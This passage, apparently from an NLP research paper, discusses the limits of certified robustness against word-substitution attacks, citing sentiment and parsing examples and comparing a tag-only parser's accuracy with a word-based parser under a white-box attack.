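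Adding more words to the list can produce a proof that guarantees an error. Huang and colleagues note that "He likes cat" and "He hates cat" differ by one word, so a sentiment classifier certified to give both the same answer must be wrong on one of them. Likewise, a parser certified to return the same tree for "Casey ate pizza with cutlery" and "Casey ate pizza with pineapple" must attach the "with" phrase wrongly in one of them.

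It is also easy to design a model that is insensitive to words. Jia and colleagues considered giving linked synonyms the same vector, so that swapping one for another would not change a classifier's output. But chains of near-synonyms would have put 19,122 of their 50,000 words in one group, including "good" and "terrible".

A parser that reads only POS tags gives the same tree after any substitution that preserves the tags, whatever the edit budget. The tag-only parser of Kasai and Frank scores 88.0% UAS on PTB development sentences with correct tags, so that score is certified against all tag-preserving edits, provided the gold trees stay the same. The word-based biaffine parser fell to 80.35% on the test sentences under the white-box attack of Zheng and colleagues. A certified parser that reads words would have to beat the tag-only score to justify the extra work.
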